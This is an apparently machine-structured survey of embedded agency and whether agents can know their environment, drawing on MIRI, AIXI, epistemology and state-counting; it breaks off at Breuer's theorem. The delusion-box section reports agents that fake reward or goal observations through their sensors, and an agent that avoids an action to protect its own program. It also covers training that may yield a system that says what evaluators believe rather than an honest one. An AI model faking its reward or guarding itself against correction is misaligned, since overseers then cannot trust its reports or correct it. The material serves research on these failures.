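# Embedded Agents and the Lack of Privileged Access to Truth About Their Environment

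## What an embedded agent is and what privileged access would mean

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so are robots, whose sensors, memory and reasoning are part of the world they have to learn about. Much of the standard theory of learning and rational choice instead describes a dualistic agent, which stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. An embedded agent seems worse placed to know its world than a dualistic one, but whether it is depends on what embedding involves and what kind of knowledge the agent is supposed to lack.

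### Alexei and Emmy

The subject is usually introduced with a pair of characters. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one of them, Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. For him the game is a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, so for any given game he can work out which presses lead to which pictures. He may not know which game he is playing, so he considers every possible game and rules out those that do not fit what he sees. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is not in the game and he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging.

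Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She has no function to feed inputs into, because whatever she chooses is one more fact about that world. She is smaller than the world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can alter herself, for better or worse, and she consists of the same material as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant condense the difference into four features. Embedded agents

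- do not have well-defined input and output channels;
- are smaller than their environment;
- can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- consist of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

The four features overlap. An environment much larger than the agent might contain a second copy of it, running the same program on the same experiences. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether Emmy should then act as though her decision steered both bodies. If she should, her influence on the world no longer runs through one controller, so the second feature leads to the first. The four features are also not a strict definition. Pace and Noosphere89, in *Embedded Agency*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, describe the topic as not yet a fully formalized research agenda, and a thermostat is part of its environment though it cannot reason about itself. Being a physical part of the environment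 is a safer criterion, and the four features describe what tends to follow for an agent of some sophistication.

### AIXI, the standard dualistic agent

Alexei has an exact counterpart in AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The machines share two tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on one, and the environment reads it and writes an observation and a reward on the other. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read.

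If the agent knew exactly which environment it was in, it could calculate which course of action would bring the most reward and take it. Hutter remarks that this assumption trivializes everything. AIXI is meant for the case in which the environment is unknown. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes how the agent uses a weighted mixture of hypotheses in place of the true environment. The mixture includes all computable environments, following the principle, which Hutter traces to Epicurus, of keeping every hypothesis consistent with the evidence. Following Ockham, simpler environments get more weight, and an environment counts as simpler if a shorter program can produce its behaviour. AIXI then plans ahead and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the mixture. How well this works when the mixture does not include the true environment is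 a separate problem.

AIXI is dualistic in two ways. First, no computer could run it exactly, although every environment it considers is computable. Demski and Garrabrant say the agent consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its world. Second, its policy, the rule that turns past experience into action, is fixed, and no event in the environment can overwrite it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They contrast AIXI with a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. In the most extreme version of that proposal, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment machine's own tape, which is the simplest form of Emmy's situation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this version yields a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

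Hutter's 2003 paper describes AIXI as an agent "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", but "embedded" there means only that the agent interacts with an environment. In the later sense of the word, AIXI is the standard example of an agent that is not embedded.

### Truth, evidence, belief and knowledge

To say what Emmy is unable to know, we need to distinguish truth, evidence, belief, and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of someone who learns from wet pavement that it rained last night. The truth depends on what happened overnight, whether or not anyone looks outside. The wet pavement is the evidence, and the belief is that it rained. On the traditional analysis, the person knows that it rained only if she believes it, she is justified in believing it, and it did rain.

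Any of them can fail while the others hold. If a street-cleaning lorry wet the pavement, she has the same evidence and an equally reasonable belief, but the belief is false. If it rained and the pavement dried before dawn, she has no evidence of the rain, though it still fell. If it rained, the pavement dried, and then the lorry wet it again, she has a true belief and good reasons for it, yet most philosophers would hesitate to say that she knows it rained. Cases of this kind are why the traditional analysis of knowledge counts only as an approximation. To say that someone lacks access to the truth about last night is to say something about her evidence, beliefs and knowledge, and does not imply that there is no such truth.

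### Privileged access, to a mind and to a world

Philosophers use "privileged access" for the special authority that people seem to have about their own minds. For example, I can normally just say whether I feel elated, while others may have to wonder. In *Varieties of Privileged Access*, Alston (1971) distinguished the kinds of superiority this might involve. He defined them for propositions of any type, so they also apply to subjects other than the mind. A person is *infallible* about a subject if it is impossible for her to believe something about it without knowing it. She is *omniscient* about it if it is impossible for something about it to be true without her knowing it. Her knowledge is *immediate* if what justifies it is not some other piece of knowledge. Knowing that it has rained is mediate if it rests on knowing that the pavement is wet, whereas knowing that one has a headache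 apparently rests on no other knowledge.

Few philosophers defend the strongest versions of privileged access, even to one's own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, who believes her therapist when he wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate is mistaken about her own attitude and unaware of the attitude she really has, so her case counts against both infallibility and omniscience.

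Applying "privileged access" to an *environment* stretches the phrase, because it usually contrasts self-knowledge with knowledge of the physical world. The philosopher Bilgrami (2010) explains it as expressing the intuition that self-knowledge is more direct and less prone to error than, for example, knowledge of the physical world. The phrase is a description when applied to environments, not an established technical term. It is not very precise even when applied to self-knowledge, since Alston lists well over a dozen senses, according to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Anyone who says that an agent lacks privileged access to its world therefore has to say which access is missing. Three forms are worth distinguishing.

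A *complete description* is an agent's model that specifies every detail of the environment. An agent has *guaranteed answers* if it is certain to answer any question about the environment correctly, which requires both infallibility and omniscience. An *independent check* is a way to compare a belief with the world without relying on further observation or memory.

A programmer has something close to all three for a world she simulates. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of black and white cells that change step by step under one fixed rule, with each cell depending only on its immediate surroundings. Suppose somebody built an agent out of patterns in the grid. The programmer can print out every cell and run the rule forward to see the grid a thousand steps later. She can also compare what the agent's memory represents about a distant region with the actual cells there, without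 using the agent's sensors. The agent has no such access to the grid, just as the programmer has none to the room she sits in.

An agent can have a complete description of its world without having guaranteed answers to questions about it. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the part of Demski and Garrabrant's work that deals with knowledge, describes an agent that is smaller than its world and knows the true physics and initial conditions, but can infer their consequences only very approximately. Its description is complete but compressed. The programmer of a Game of Life faces a similar problem, because patterns in the game can carry out any computation, and no general procedure can tell, for every starting grid, whether a given pattern will ever appear. Conversely, an agent that could look up any single fact on request would have guaranteed answers while storing hardly any description.

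The independent check is the hardest of the three to match with anything in Alston. His notion of immediacy is too weak, because immediate knowledge can still depend on the senses. Some philosophers hold that seeing a fire in the fireplace gives immediate knowledge of it, and Alston points out that this knowledge still requires working eyes. An independent check could not depend on the eyes. It is closer to what he calls causal immediacy, in which no chain of intermediaries runs between the fact and the belief. Alston thinks we know too little to say whether beliefs about our own minds are causally immediate, but he is sure that no tree is the immediate cause of any of his beliefs.

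An embedded agent's mind is part of its environment. If a person cannot be wrong about being in pain, she has privileged access to one fact about her environment. Descartes' argument that one cannot be mistaken in thinking that one exists would, if sound, add another. A denial of privileged access is plausible only for the environment at large, though these exceptions would do little to help someone find out whether it rained.

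### Ordinary ignorance and what embedding could add

Like an embedded agent, Alexei may not know everything about his environment. He may not know which game he is playing, just as AIXI cannot read its environment's work tape. He also has no independent check while he plays, since everything he learns about the game reaches him through the screen. His advantage is that he is larger than the game. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it, think through the consequences of every course of action and, when unsure, consider every way the environment could be. They write that an embedded agent can do none of these, "at least not in any straightforward way".

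So an example of something Emmy does not know proves little about embedding on its own. If Alexei would also not know it in otherwise similar circumstances, then her being inside the world does not explain her ignorance.

A recent formal model suggests that some of Emmy's ignorance is of this ordinary kind. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) represent an embedded agent as an automaton, a simple machine with inputs, outputs and an internal state, that runs inside a larger computational world such as the Game of Life. They require that, over some number of steps, the input cells are the only cells outside the automaton that affect its internal state. They prove that an automaton meeting this condition is equivalent to an agent facing a partially observable Markov decision process, a textbook problem in which an agent acts on a separate world whose state it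 sees only in part. An embedded agent that meets the condition can therefore be described as an agent outside the world with a limited view of it. Whether real agents meet the condition, and who decides where their boundaries lie, are open to dispute.

The same model also limits the agent in a way that the dualistic picture does not. The automaton's capacity cannot exceed the size of its finite internal state, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can never realize. Lewandowski and colleagues observe that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can keep enlarging the agent until its capacity exceeds that of a given environment. An embedded agent can also grow, but the world that contains it always has greater capacity. This may be a limit due to embedding, but the proof concerns the behaviour an automaton can produce, and a further argument is needed to connect that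 with what the agent can know.

The claim examined here is that an embedded agent, because it is part of its environment, has no complete description of that environment, no guaranteed answers about it and no independent check on its beliefs about it, and that being inside the world adds to the ignorance an outside agent could also have. Such a limit could lie in the agent, in which case more memory or better sensors would remove it. It could lie in the environment, whose structure would then defeat any agent, however well built and wherever placed. Or it could lie in the relation between the two, which would be evident if one agent could not find out some fact about the world while a second agent, no more powerful but differently placed, could. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) makes a parallel formal division, with separate models for the environment,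 the agent and the joint process they form when coupled.

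## Evidence that reaches the agent only through its own sensors and memory

Sceptics have long denied that anybody has an independent check on beliefs about the world. Applied to an agent, their argument has three premises:

1. An agent's beliefs depend on the world only through the agent's internal states, such as the signals from its sensors and the contents of its memory.
2. Different worlds can produce the same internal states.
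3. To know which world it is in, an agent must be able to rule out every other world that would produce the same internal states.

The first two premises imply that the agent has no independent way to check its beliefs, because the result of comparing a belief with the world can reach the agent only as another internal state. Together with the third premise, this implies that the agent does not know which world it is in.

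In the best-known version, I am a brain in a vat and a computer produces all my experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* traces the idea to Descartes' evil genius, a deceiver who makes a person wrong about nearly everything. If I were such a brain, my experience would be just as it is now, so the sceptic concludes that I do not know that I am not one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* adds the premise that if I know any ordinary fact, then I know that I am not a brain in a vat. With this premise, the sceptic can conclude that I do not know any ordinary facts.

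An agent may be unable to tell which of several worlds it is in and still be right about what they have in common. If the pavement is wet in every world that fits the agent's internal states, it does not need to tell those worlds apart to be right that the pavement is wet. The brain in a vat is a threatening example because so little of what we ordinarily believe would be true there.

### Two worlds that no observation separates

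Suppose a robot watches a street through a camera. In world A the camera works normally. In world B a machine behind the lens replaces the pictures with invented ones. Each minute the robot sees either a car or an empty road, and in both worlds the probability of a car is 0.3, whatever came before. The robot starts out 90 per cent confident that it is in world A, so its odds are 9 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, tells it how to change them:

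new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation in A ÷ probability of the observation in B)

The robot multiplies its odds of 9 to 1 by 0.3/0.3 if it sees a car and by 0.7/0.7 if it sees an empty road, so the odds are still 9 to 1 after a million minutes. This is called underdetermination. The same evidence fits two different environments equally well, so more of it does not help the robot tell them apart.

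The match between the two worlds has to be exact. In a third world, C, the machine is slightly off and shows a car with probability 0.2. Each car multiplies the odds of A against C by 1.5, and each empty minute by 0.875. If the robot is in world A and sees 30 cars in its first 100 minutes, these factors multiply to about 17, which raises odds of 9 to 1 to roughly 150 to 1.

The match must also hold whatever the robot does. If the robot can roll a ball into the road and watch for it, the machine in world B has to show the ball. If two worlds match only for the course of action the robot happens to take, it could discover the difference, though it may never try the action that would reveal it.

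Underdetermination does not make the robot's belief unreasonable or false. If it is in world A, it has 90 per cent confidence in the truth and will keep it. But all of that confidence comes from the prior, the probabilities it began with. A preference for simple worlds, like the one built into AIXI, might justify starting with more confidence in A than in B, but that preference is not something the robot learned by looking at the street. (A prior that gave the true world no probability at all would cause a different problem.)

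Underdetermination also limits dualistic agents, since this example doesn't depend on the robot being part of the world it watches. If two games showed Alexei, the video-game player, the same pictures for every possible sequence of button presses, he could never find out which one he was playing. Similarly, if two environment programs give the same outputs for all possible actions, AIXI keeps both or discards both.

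A dualistic agent has a record of its evidence that the environment cannot alter. AIXI, for example, may be wrong about what lies behind its observations but not about which observations it has had. An embedded agent's sensors and memory are part of the environment and can be changed by it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent may take large risks if it does not recognize that something outside it could alter its memory or its computing device.

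A dualistic model can describe tampering with an agent's sensors, but it has to be changed to describe tampering with the agent's memory. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the usual dualistic framework can count the agent's body, including its sensors, as part of the environment, so even a dualistic agent can predict that a falling anvil will cut off its observations. He said the framework is fairly safe as long as we can treat the brain as unbreakable, ageless and unaffected by things like drugs and heat.

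### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes agents that can interfere with their own sensors. It splits the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box" that stands between the inner environment and the agent. One part of each action goes to the inner environment, and the other is a program that the box uses to convert the inner environment's observation into the one the agent receives. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident of the box's existence as their argument requires.

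They then compare four agents, all variants of AIXI with unlimited computing power and the same way of learning. The agents differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

A *reinforcement-learning agent* values reward, which arrives as part of its observation. It can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate that an agent expecting an average reward of r without the box will start to use it, at the latest, when its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is half the maximum, this threshold is two-thirds.

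A *goal-seeking agent* values reaching a goal, the sooner the better, and judges success only by a pattern in its observations. It uses the box if faking the pattern is quicker than actually reaching the goal. It can do so even when the box is unlikely to exist. If faking takes three steps and reaching the goal takes ten, the agent uses the box when the probability that it exists is above 1/128.

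A *prediction-seeking agent* values correct predictions of its next observation. In a complicated environment, it makes many errors before it learns the pattern, but fewer before it learns that the box exists. It then programs the box to produce a predictable sequence and stops receiving the observations that might surprise it.

A *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out possible environments by minimizing the total prior probability of those still consistent with its history. It cannot learn which inner environment lies behind the box from observations it wrote itself, so the total cannot fall below the prior probability of all the environments that contain a box. Observations from the inner environment could lower the total further, towards the probability of the true environment alone, so the agent does better by leaving the box off.

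Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers would expect. Orseau told Muehlhauser that this is because "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment." An agent already knows whatever it would plant there, so it learns nothing by finding it. Reward can be faked because a reward-seeking agent values the signal regardless of its cause.

Ring and Orseau present these results as statements supported by arguments, not as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows the true environment, and shows only that it will not use the box consistently. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. Orseau also conceded to Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. It may mistake random noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, which he said one could well regard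 as self-delusion. At the time, he was finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter on an agent for random environments that would not have this defect.

"Delusion" is in some ways a misleading word for what happens to the other three agents, because they use the box in the correct belief that it is there. The reinforcement-learning agent can still observe the world, since it can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do lose sight of the world, because they have to replace the observations that their utility depends on. Other designers have tried to prevent this by changing the utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, note that utility functions other than reward can prevent self-delusion, and Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical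 Artificial Intelligence*, proposes utility functions defined on the agent's model of the environment.

A remedy of this kind gives an agent a reason to keep looking at the world, but not an independent check. If the machine in world B has no off switch, a knowledge-seeking robot will also stay at 9 to 1 forever. The delusion box is also still a dualistic model, since nothing in the environment can change the agent's program. Being embedded makes environments like the delusion box more likely, because an agent in the real world probably has considerable control over its immediate surroundings, including what its sensors pick up.

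In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They describe an agent that values only keeping its original program, in an environment that deletes the program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough experience, the agent never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless. Dualistic agents such as AIXI can also stop exploring, and Ring and Orseau adapt their argument from a proof about AIXI. Embedding gives an agent another reason to stop, which is to protect its own program. The prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a "cruel dilemma" because it needs information about its surroundings to survive, but gathering that information means making the errors it wants to avoid.

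### When the environment can rewrite memory

A dualistic agent can permanently rule out any world that contradicts its observations. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) examine what happens when this no longer holds. At each step in their model, the environment outputs the entire history stored in the agent's memory, which the environment may have altered. The first agents they consider have unlimited computing power and programs that are safe from interference, but they do not suspect that their memories may have been altered.

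Such an agent can catch some forgeries. If it follows a fixed rule, it can work out what it would have done at each point in the recorded history. If the record contains an action it would not have taken, something has changed the record.

But an environment can get around this test. It could let the agent's memory grow by ten steps, delete the last five, change the last remaining observation, and repeat. Every action still in the record is one the agent would have taken, because it chose each one based on the observations recorded before it. After a thousand steps, the environment has altered the memory about a hundred times, and the agent remembers only about five hundred steps, all of which look genuine.

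A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, so Orseau and Ring also consider agents that know how much time has passed. Even then, an environment can deceive a prediction-seeking agent infinitely often. In simple environments the agent's behaviour eventually becomes predictable, so the environment can compute what the agent would have done in a different past. It can then alternate between a history in which every observation was 0 and one in which every observation was 1. The agent has access only to the current version, which is always consistent with the agent's rule for acting. Orseau and Ring make a similar argument about the reinforcement-learning agent, which also becomes predictable in some environments. Encrypting the memory would help, at best, only in environments that let the agent write to it.

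The knowledge-seeking agent again does better. The argument is that an environment can deceive this agent only finitely many times if the agent has a clock, because no environment can consistently predict the agent's actions, and a convincing forgery seems to require such predictions. An acknowledged gap is that an environment might be able to produce a consistent forgery by systematically transforming the genuine history, without predicting anything.

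These results imply that the robot has to infer its past, just as it has to infer the state of the street. It may have watched the road for a year, or something may have written that year into its memory a moment ago. If its current memory is equally probable in both cases, consulting the memory will not change the odds between them. A notebook or a second camera could provide evidence by contradicting the memory, but they are also parts of the world. An embedded agent therefore has to infer its past observations from what its memory contains now, whereas a dualistic agent can always take them as given.

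Unreliable memory adds to underdetermination and affects how an agent should act. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that repeatedly resets the agent's memory to the same state and gives a reward only if the agent departs from an action it took earlier. An agent that always does the same thing in the same state never gets the reward. If two actions are available, an agent that chooses between them by coin toss gets it half the time. Choosing at random can therefore help an agent that cannot rely on its memory, whereas AIXI, in its dualistic setting, is optimal without it.

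An agent designed to allow for tampering has a harder time interpreting its memory. It does not know what time it is, and it needs to know which environments and past actions could have produced that memory. But its past actions depended on how it interpreted earlier memories. Orseau and Ring avoid an infinite regress by averaging over all the action sequences the agent could have taken, giving less weight to later times. They suspect there may be no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities.

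Lewandowski and colleagues could describe an embedded automaton as an outside agent with a limited view on the condition that the environment changes its internal state only through its input cells. An environment that rewrites memory directly also breaks this condition. Counting the memory as another input, as Orseau and Ring's model in effect does, would restore it, but the agent could then no longer reliably carry anything from one step to the next.

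### Knowledge without a check

Many philosophers accept the first two premises of the sceptical argument and reject the third. Externalists hold that a person can know something because of facts about how she came to believe it, even if she has no access to those facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature, which it can do without checking its own readings.

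Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that whether a belief is justified depends on what causes or sustains it. He left open whether the believer knows that it is justified or can say why. He also argued that a guarantee of truth is not enough to justify a belief. In his example, the only way to believe "I am in brain-state B" is to be in brain-state B, and a surgeon puts a patient into that state. The patient suddenly believes, for no reason she could give, that she is in brain-state B. She cannot be wrong, but Goldman denies that her belief is justified, because of how she came to hold it. An embedded agent might likewise have unfailingly correct beliefs about some part of its own hardware without any justification for them.

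On an externalist view, the robot in world A knows that a car has just passed, because a working camera caused its belief. The robot in world B has the same pictures and confidence but does not know this. I think this is a good reply to the claim that the robot knows nothing about the street. Someone who sees wet pavement through her window can know that it is wet without proving that the window is not a screen. But the reply makes the robot's knowledge depend on being in a world like A, and the robot cannot confirm that it is.

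Embedding also makes it harder to say when a process is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes local reliability, which concerns situations linked to the current one, from global reliability, which concerns a process across its many uses. Suppose a robot's memory is accurate almost everywhere, but today the robot is in a building where an intruder could easily have altered that memory and happened not to. The memory is globally reliable but perhaps not locally reliable, so externalists could disagree about whether the robot knows what it did this morning.

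Robert Nozick's version of externalism requires that a belief track the truth, which means roughly that the person would not hold it if it were false. If no car had passed, the robot in world A would have seen an empty road and would not have believed in the car, so that belief passes the test. Its belief that it is not in world B fails, since it would believe the same thing in world B. Nozick accepts that the robot knows a car passed but does not know that no machine is inventing its pictures. He therefore rejects the premise that ordinary knowledge requires knowing that one is not a brain in a vat. His reply has the odd consequence that someone can know she has hands without knowing that she is not a handless brain in a vat.

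Otto Neurath and W. V. Quine offer a different reply, which does not depend on the agent being in a favourable world. Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Quine adopted the image. On this view, we correct some beliefs by relying on others, as when someone who doubts her watch looks at the station clock, so the lack of a check independent of all our beliefs is no reason to give up on knowledge.

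Orseau and Ring's agents provide an unusually exact test of the Neurath–Quine reply. An agent that compares its recorded actions with its own rule for acting is repairing its beliefs from within. It can discover forgeries this way, and more of them with a reliable clock, but in each case it relies on something the environment cannot change. Orseau and Ring observe that if the environment could also alter the agent's program, the agent could no longer tell whether it had produced the recorded actions, since its earlier program might have been different. Repair from within also requires an inconsistency, and the robot that compares worlds A and B never finds one. The reply explains how an agent can improve its beliefs, but it does not imply that the agent will ever learn which world it is in.

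Hilary Putnam attacked the second premise, at least for one kind of world. He argued in 1981 that a word refers to a thing only if the speaker has the right causal connection with that thing. Someone who has always been a brain in a vat has never had such a connection with a real vat. When it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its word "vat" refers to the vats in its simulated experience, if to anything, and it is not in one of those. So the thought is false whether a brain in a vat or anyone else has it.

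Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, reports a common response that the argument proves too much, because if meaning depends on causes outside the mind, we may not know what our own words mean. Ludwig rejects this response, but he also criticizes Putnam's argument for the causal theory of reference. For an embedded agent, the more important problem is that Putnam's argument applies only to a brain that has always been in the vat, while embedding also makes it possible for somebody to tamper with an agent's sensors or memory later. A robot that watched real streets for years has the causal connections it needs to think about streets and cameras. If somebody installed a machine behind its lens last night, it can think "a machine is inventing my pictures", and its thought will be true. If somebody rewrote its memory yesterday, it can likewise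 have the true thought that its memory was rewritten.

### Do capable agents come to have accurate models?

Another reply is that an agent that acts well in a wide range of circumstances presumably has an accurate picture of the world. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise version of this idea. The paper is about how developers could train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers cannot observe. It relies on a theorem that Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published in 2024.

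The theorem represents the environment as a network of variables, with arrows showing which variables influence which. Some variables describe the environment, one is the agent's decision, and one is its utility. An agent is *robustly capable* if it makes the best possible decision under every shift in the environment, where a shift changes how some variables behave. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that answers questions about the weather using a station's measurements. If the station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, a robustly capable system stops repeating the reading and infers the wind from its other information. To respond correctly to every such change, the system needs to represent how the readings depend on the weather. According to the theorem, for almost all environments of the right kind, an agent's model of the environment becomes arbitrarily accurate as the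 agent approaches full robust capability. The model's errors shrink at least in proportion to the agent's regret, which is the utility the agent loses by not acting optimally.

An agent with an accurate model can still give wrong answers. Friedl and colleagues imagine a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. He may understand perfectly how reliable they are and still make a wrong call, and nobody in his position could have done better. Friedl and colleagues therefore prove a second result for agents that are "in a position to correctly guess" a variable. An agent is in this position if its observations always single out one most probable value, and that value is almost certainly the true one. Above some threshold of capability, such an agent's best guesses are always correct.

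The robot watching the street is not in this position. If a machine invents the pictures in one case out of ten, a perfectly capable robot will have the probabilities right, always answer that there is no machine, and be wrong one time in ten. Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent is in a position to guess a variable correctly exactly when its observations give the true value a probability of 1. Their result thus assumes that the variable is not underdetermined, so it cannot be used to argue against underdetermination.

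The theorem about accurate models does not need that condition, so it could still mean that capable agents learn how their world works. It has several other assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision with a single measure of utility, and the best decision rule for one version of the environment is not the best for every other.
- The decision is *unmediated*: it affects nothing in the environment that in turn affects utility.
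- The agent's model contains the same variables as the true one.
- The agent is never mistaken about what it observes.

An embedded agent can sometimes come close to making an unmediated decision. A computer that reports yesterday's weather gives off some heat, but its answer has no effect on whether it rained. The assumption that decisions are unmediated fails if someone asks the computer whether shops will run out of umbrellas tomorrow and its customers act on the answer. It also fails for the delusion box, where the agent's action programs the box, and the box changes the observation, which contains the reward. Ordinary ways of gathering evidence, such as turning a camera or walking to a window, also work by changing something that later decisions depend on. Friedl and colleagues note that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have partly extended the theorem to decisions with such effects, so the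 assumption may be less restrictive than it looks.

Rewriting the agent's memory creates a problem for the last assumption. If "what it observes" includes what it saw this morning, an agent with an altered memory is mistaken about what it observes. If the agent instead observes only the present contents of its memory, it may well be right about those, but this morning's events become hidden variables that it has to infer. It is not in a position to guess them correctly if its memory could have been forged undetectably.

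Robust capability also requires more than a good track record. The definition covers every possible shift, and the agent chooses its decision rule for each shift as if it knew which one had occurred. In the weather example, the system learns that the gauge has jammed, but an embedded agent often has to discover this from the same sensors that might have failed. However well it has done so far, it has also met only some of the possible shifts. The paper's main result depends on a similar gap in evidence. If evaluators make no mistakes during training, an honest system and one that says whatever they would believe can behave identically throughout training and then differently in new circumstances. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest one. Like the robot observing the street, the developers have only limited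 evidence about the system.

The theorem does imply that an agent has a nearly accurate model of the relevant variables if it meets the theorem's assumptions and is robustly capable. But before an agent could use this to check its beliefs, it would have to establish that it is robustly capable, using only its own observations and memory. The model may also cover only a small part of the world. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent represents every variable in the environment, which is reasonable when the environment is a weather station and a few measurements. If the environment is the whole world, the agent would need the capacity to represent all of it, including its own sensors, memory and reasoning.

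## Why a part cannot in general hold a complete model of the whole

An embedded agent would have to store a complete description of its world inside itself. Demski and Garrabrant argue that it doesn't have enough room. The agent is part of its environment, so modelling the environment in every detail means modelling itself in every detail. Its self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent while being only one part of it.

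This argument clearly holds for scale models made of the same bricks as the original, but less clearly for descriptions, which can be much smaller than what they describe. Counting the states of a very small world shows what the argument requires.

### Counting states

Suppose a world consists of ten lamps, each on or off, and three of the lamps are the agent. The world has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and the agent has 2³ = 8. The agent's beliefs at a given moment can depend only on which of its eight states it is in, because it has nothing else to hold beliefs with. If all 1,024 world states are possible, each agent state can occur with any of the 128 settings of the other seven lamps, so the agent's beliefs must be the same in all 128 cases.

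With eight states, the agent can give at most eight different complete descriptions of the world, so it can be right in at most eight of the 1,024 world states. Changing the code that turns its states into descriptions can change which world states it gets right, but no code can raise this limit.

The figure of 128 applies to an agent that has learned nothing, since its lamps are compatible with every setting of the others. Observing something rules out some of the combinations. Suppose the agent starts with its lamps off and then copies lamps 4, 5 and 6. Only 128 combinations of the ten lamps can now occur, one for each setting of the seven outside lamps, and each agent state is compatible with 16 of them. The agent knows the exact state of lamps 4 to 6 but nothing about lamps 7 to 10. It could spread its knowledge across the lamps differently, but its eight states can never distinguish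 all 128 outside settings.

Here the agent is ignorant only of the lamps outside it. It needs no extra room to record its own state, because the state itself serves as the record. Demski and Garrabrant's point about self-models applies to an agent that keeps its model in one part of itself. If lamp 1 is the agent's memory and lamps 2 and 3 do its reasoning, the memory has only two states. If all combinations of lamps are possible, each memory state is compatible with 512 world states, which differ in the reasoning lamps as well as the outside ones. Most real agents also keep their model in only part of themselves; a brain, for example, does not use every cell to store beliefs.

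Being part of the world is not enough to prevent an agent from holding a complete description of it. If an agent made of five lamps starts with them all off and then copies the other five lamps in its world, only 32 combinations can occur, each with a different agent state. The agent's state then determines the state of the whole world, including the agent itself. The size argument therefore also requires the agent to have fewer states than the rest of the world might be in, which is true of any person or robot we know of.

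### Worlds with few possible states

Even a small agent's state can determine the state of a large world if that world's laws are strict enough. Suppose the agent is lamps 1 to 3 in a row of ten, lamps 4 to 6 and lamps 7 to 9 always repeat the agent's pattern, and lamp 10 is always off. Only eight world states are then possible, and each contains a different agent state, so the agent's three lamps determine all ten. The same would be true of a row of a million lamps if the laws determined every other lamp from those three.

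The agent's state determines the world's state only if no two lawful world states share an agent state. Having only eight lawful world states does not guarantee this. If the laws kept the agent's lamps off while the other seven lamps varied among eight patterns, the agent would be in the same state in all eight worlds.

The size argument therefore tacitly assumes that the possible states of the world outnumber the states of the agent. Whether this is true depends on what "possible" means. If the world is deterministic and could have begun in only one way, just one state is possible at any given time, and counting states implies no limit. If "possible" means consistent with the laws of physics under any starting conditions, the possible states of our world vastly outnumber the states of anyone's brain. A theorist who wants to know whether an agent can find out which world it is in needs a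 range of candidate worlds, and the argument's conclusion depends largely on the size of that range.

An agent's state can fix the state of the world without giving the agent a description it can use. In the world of repeating lamps, three lamps that belonged to no agent would fix the rest of the row equally well. To infer the rest of the row from its own state, the agent would have to rely on the law of repetition, and its reasons for believing that law come through the same sensors and memory as its other beliefs about the world. The five-lamp agent likewise has to rely on its lamps having been off at the start, which its present state does not guarantee if the environment can rewrite its memory.

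### Breuer's theorem

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), the philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved, without a counting argument, that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer.

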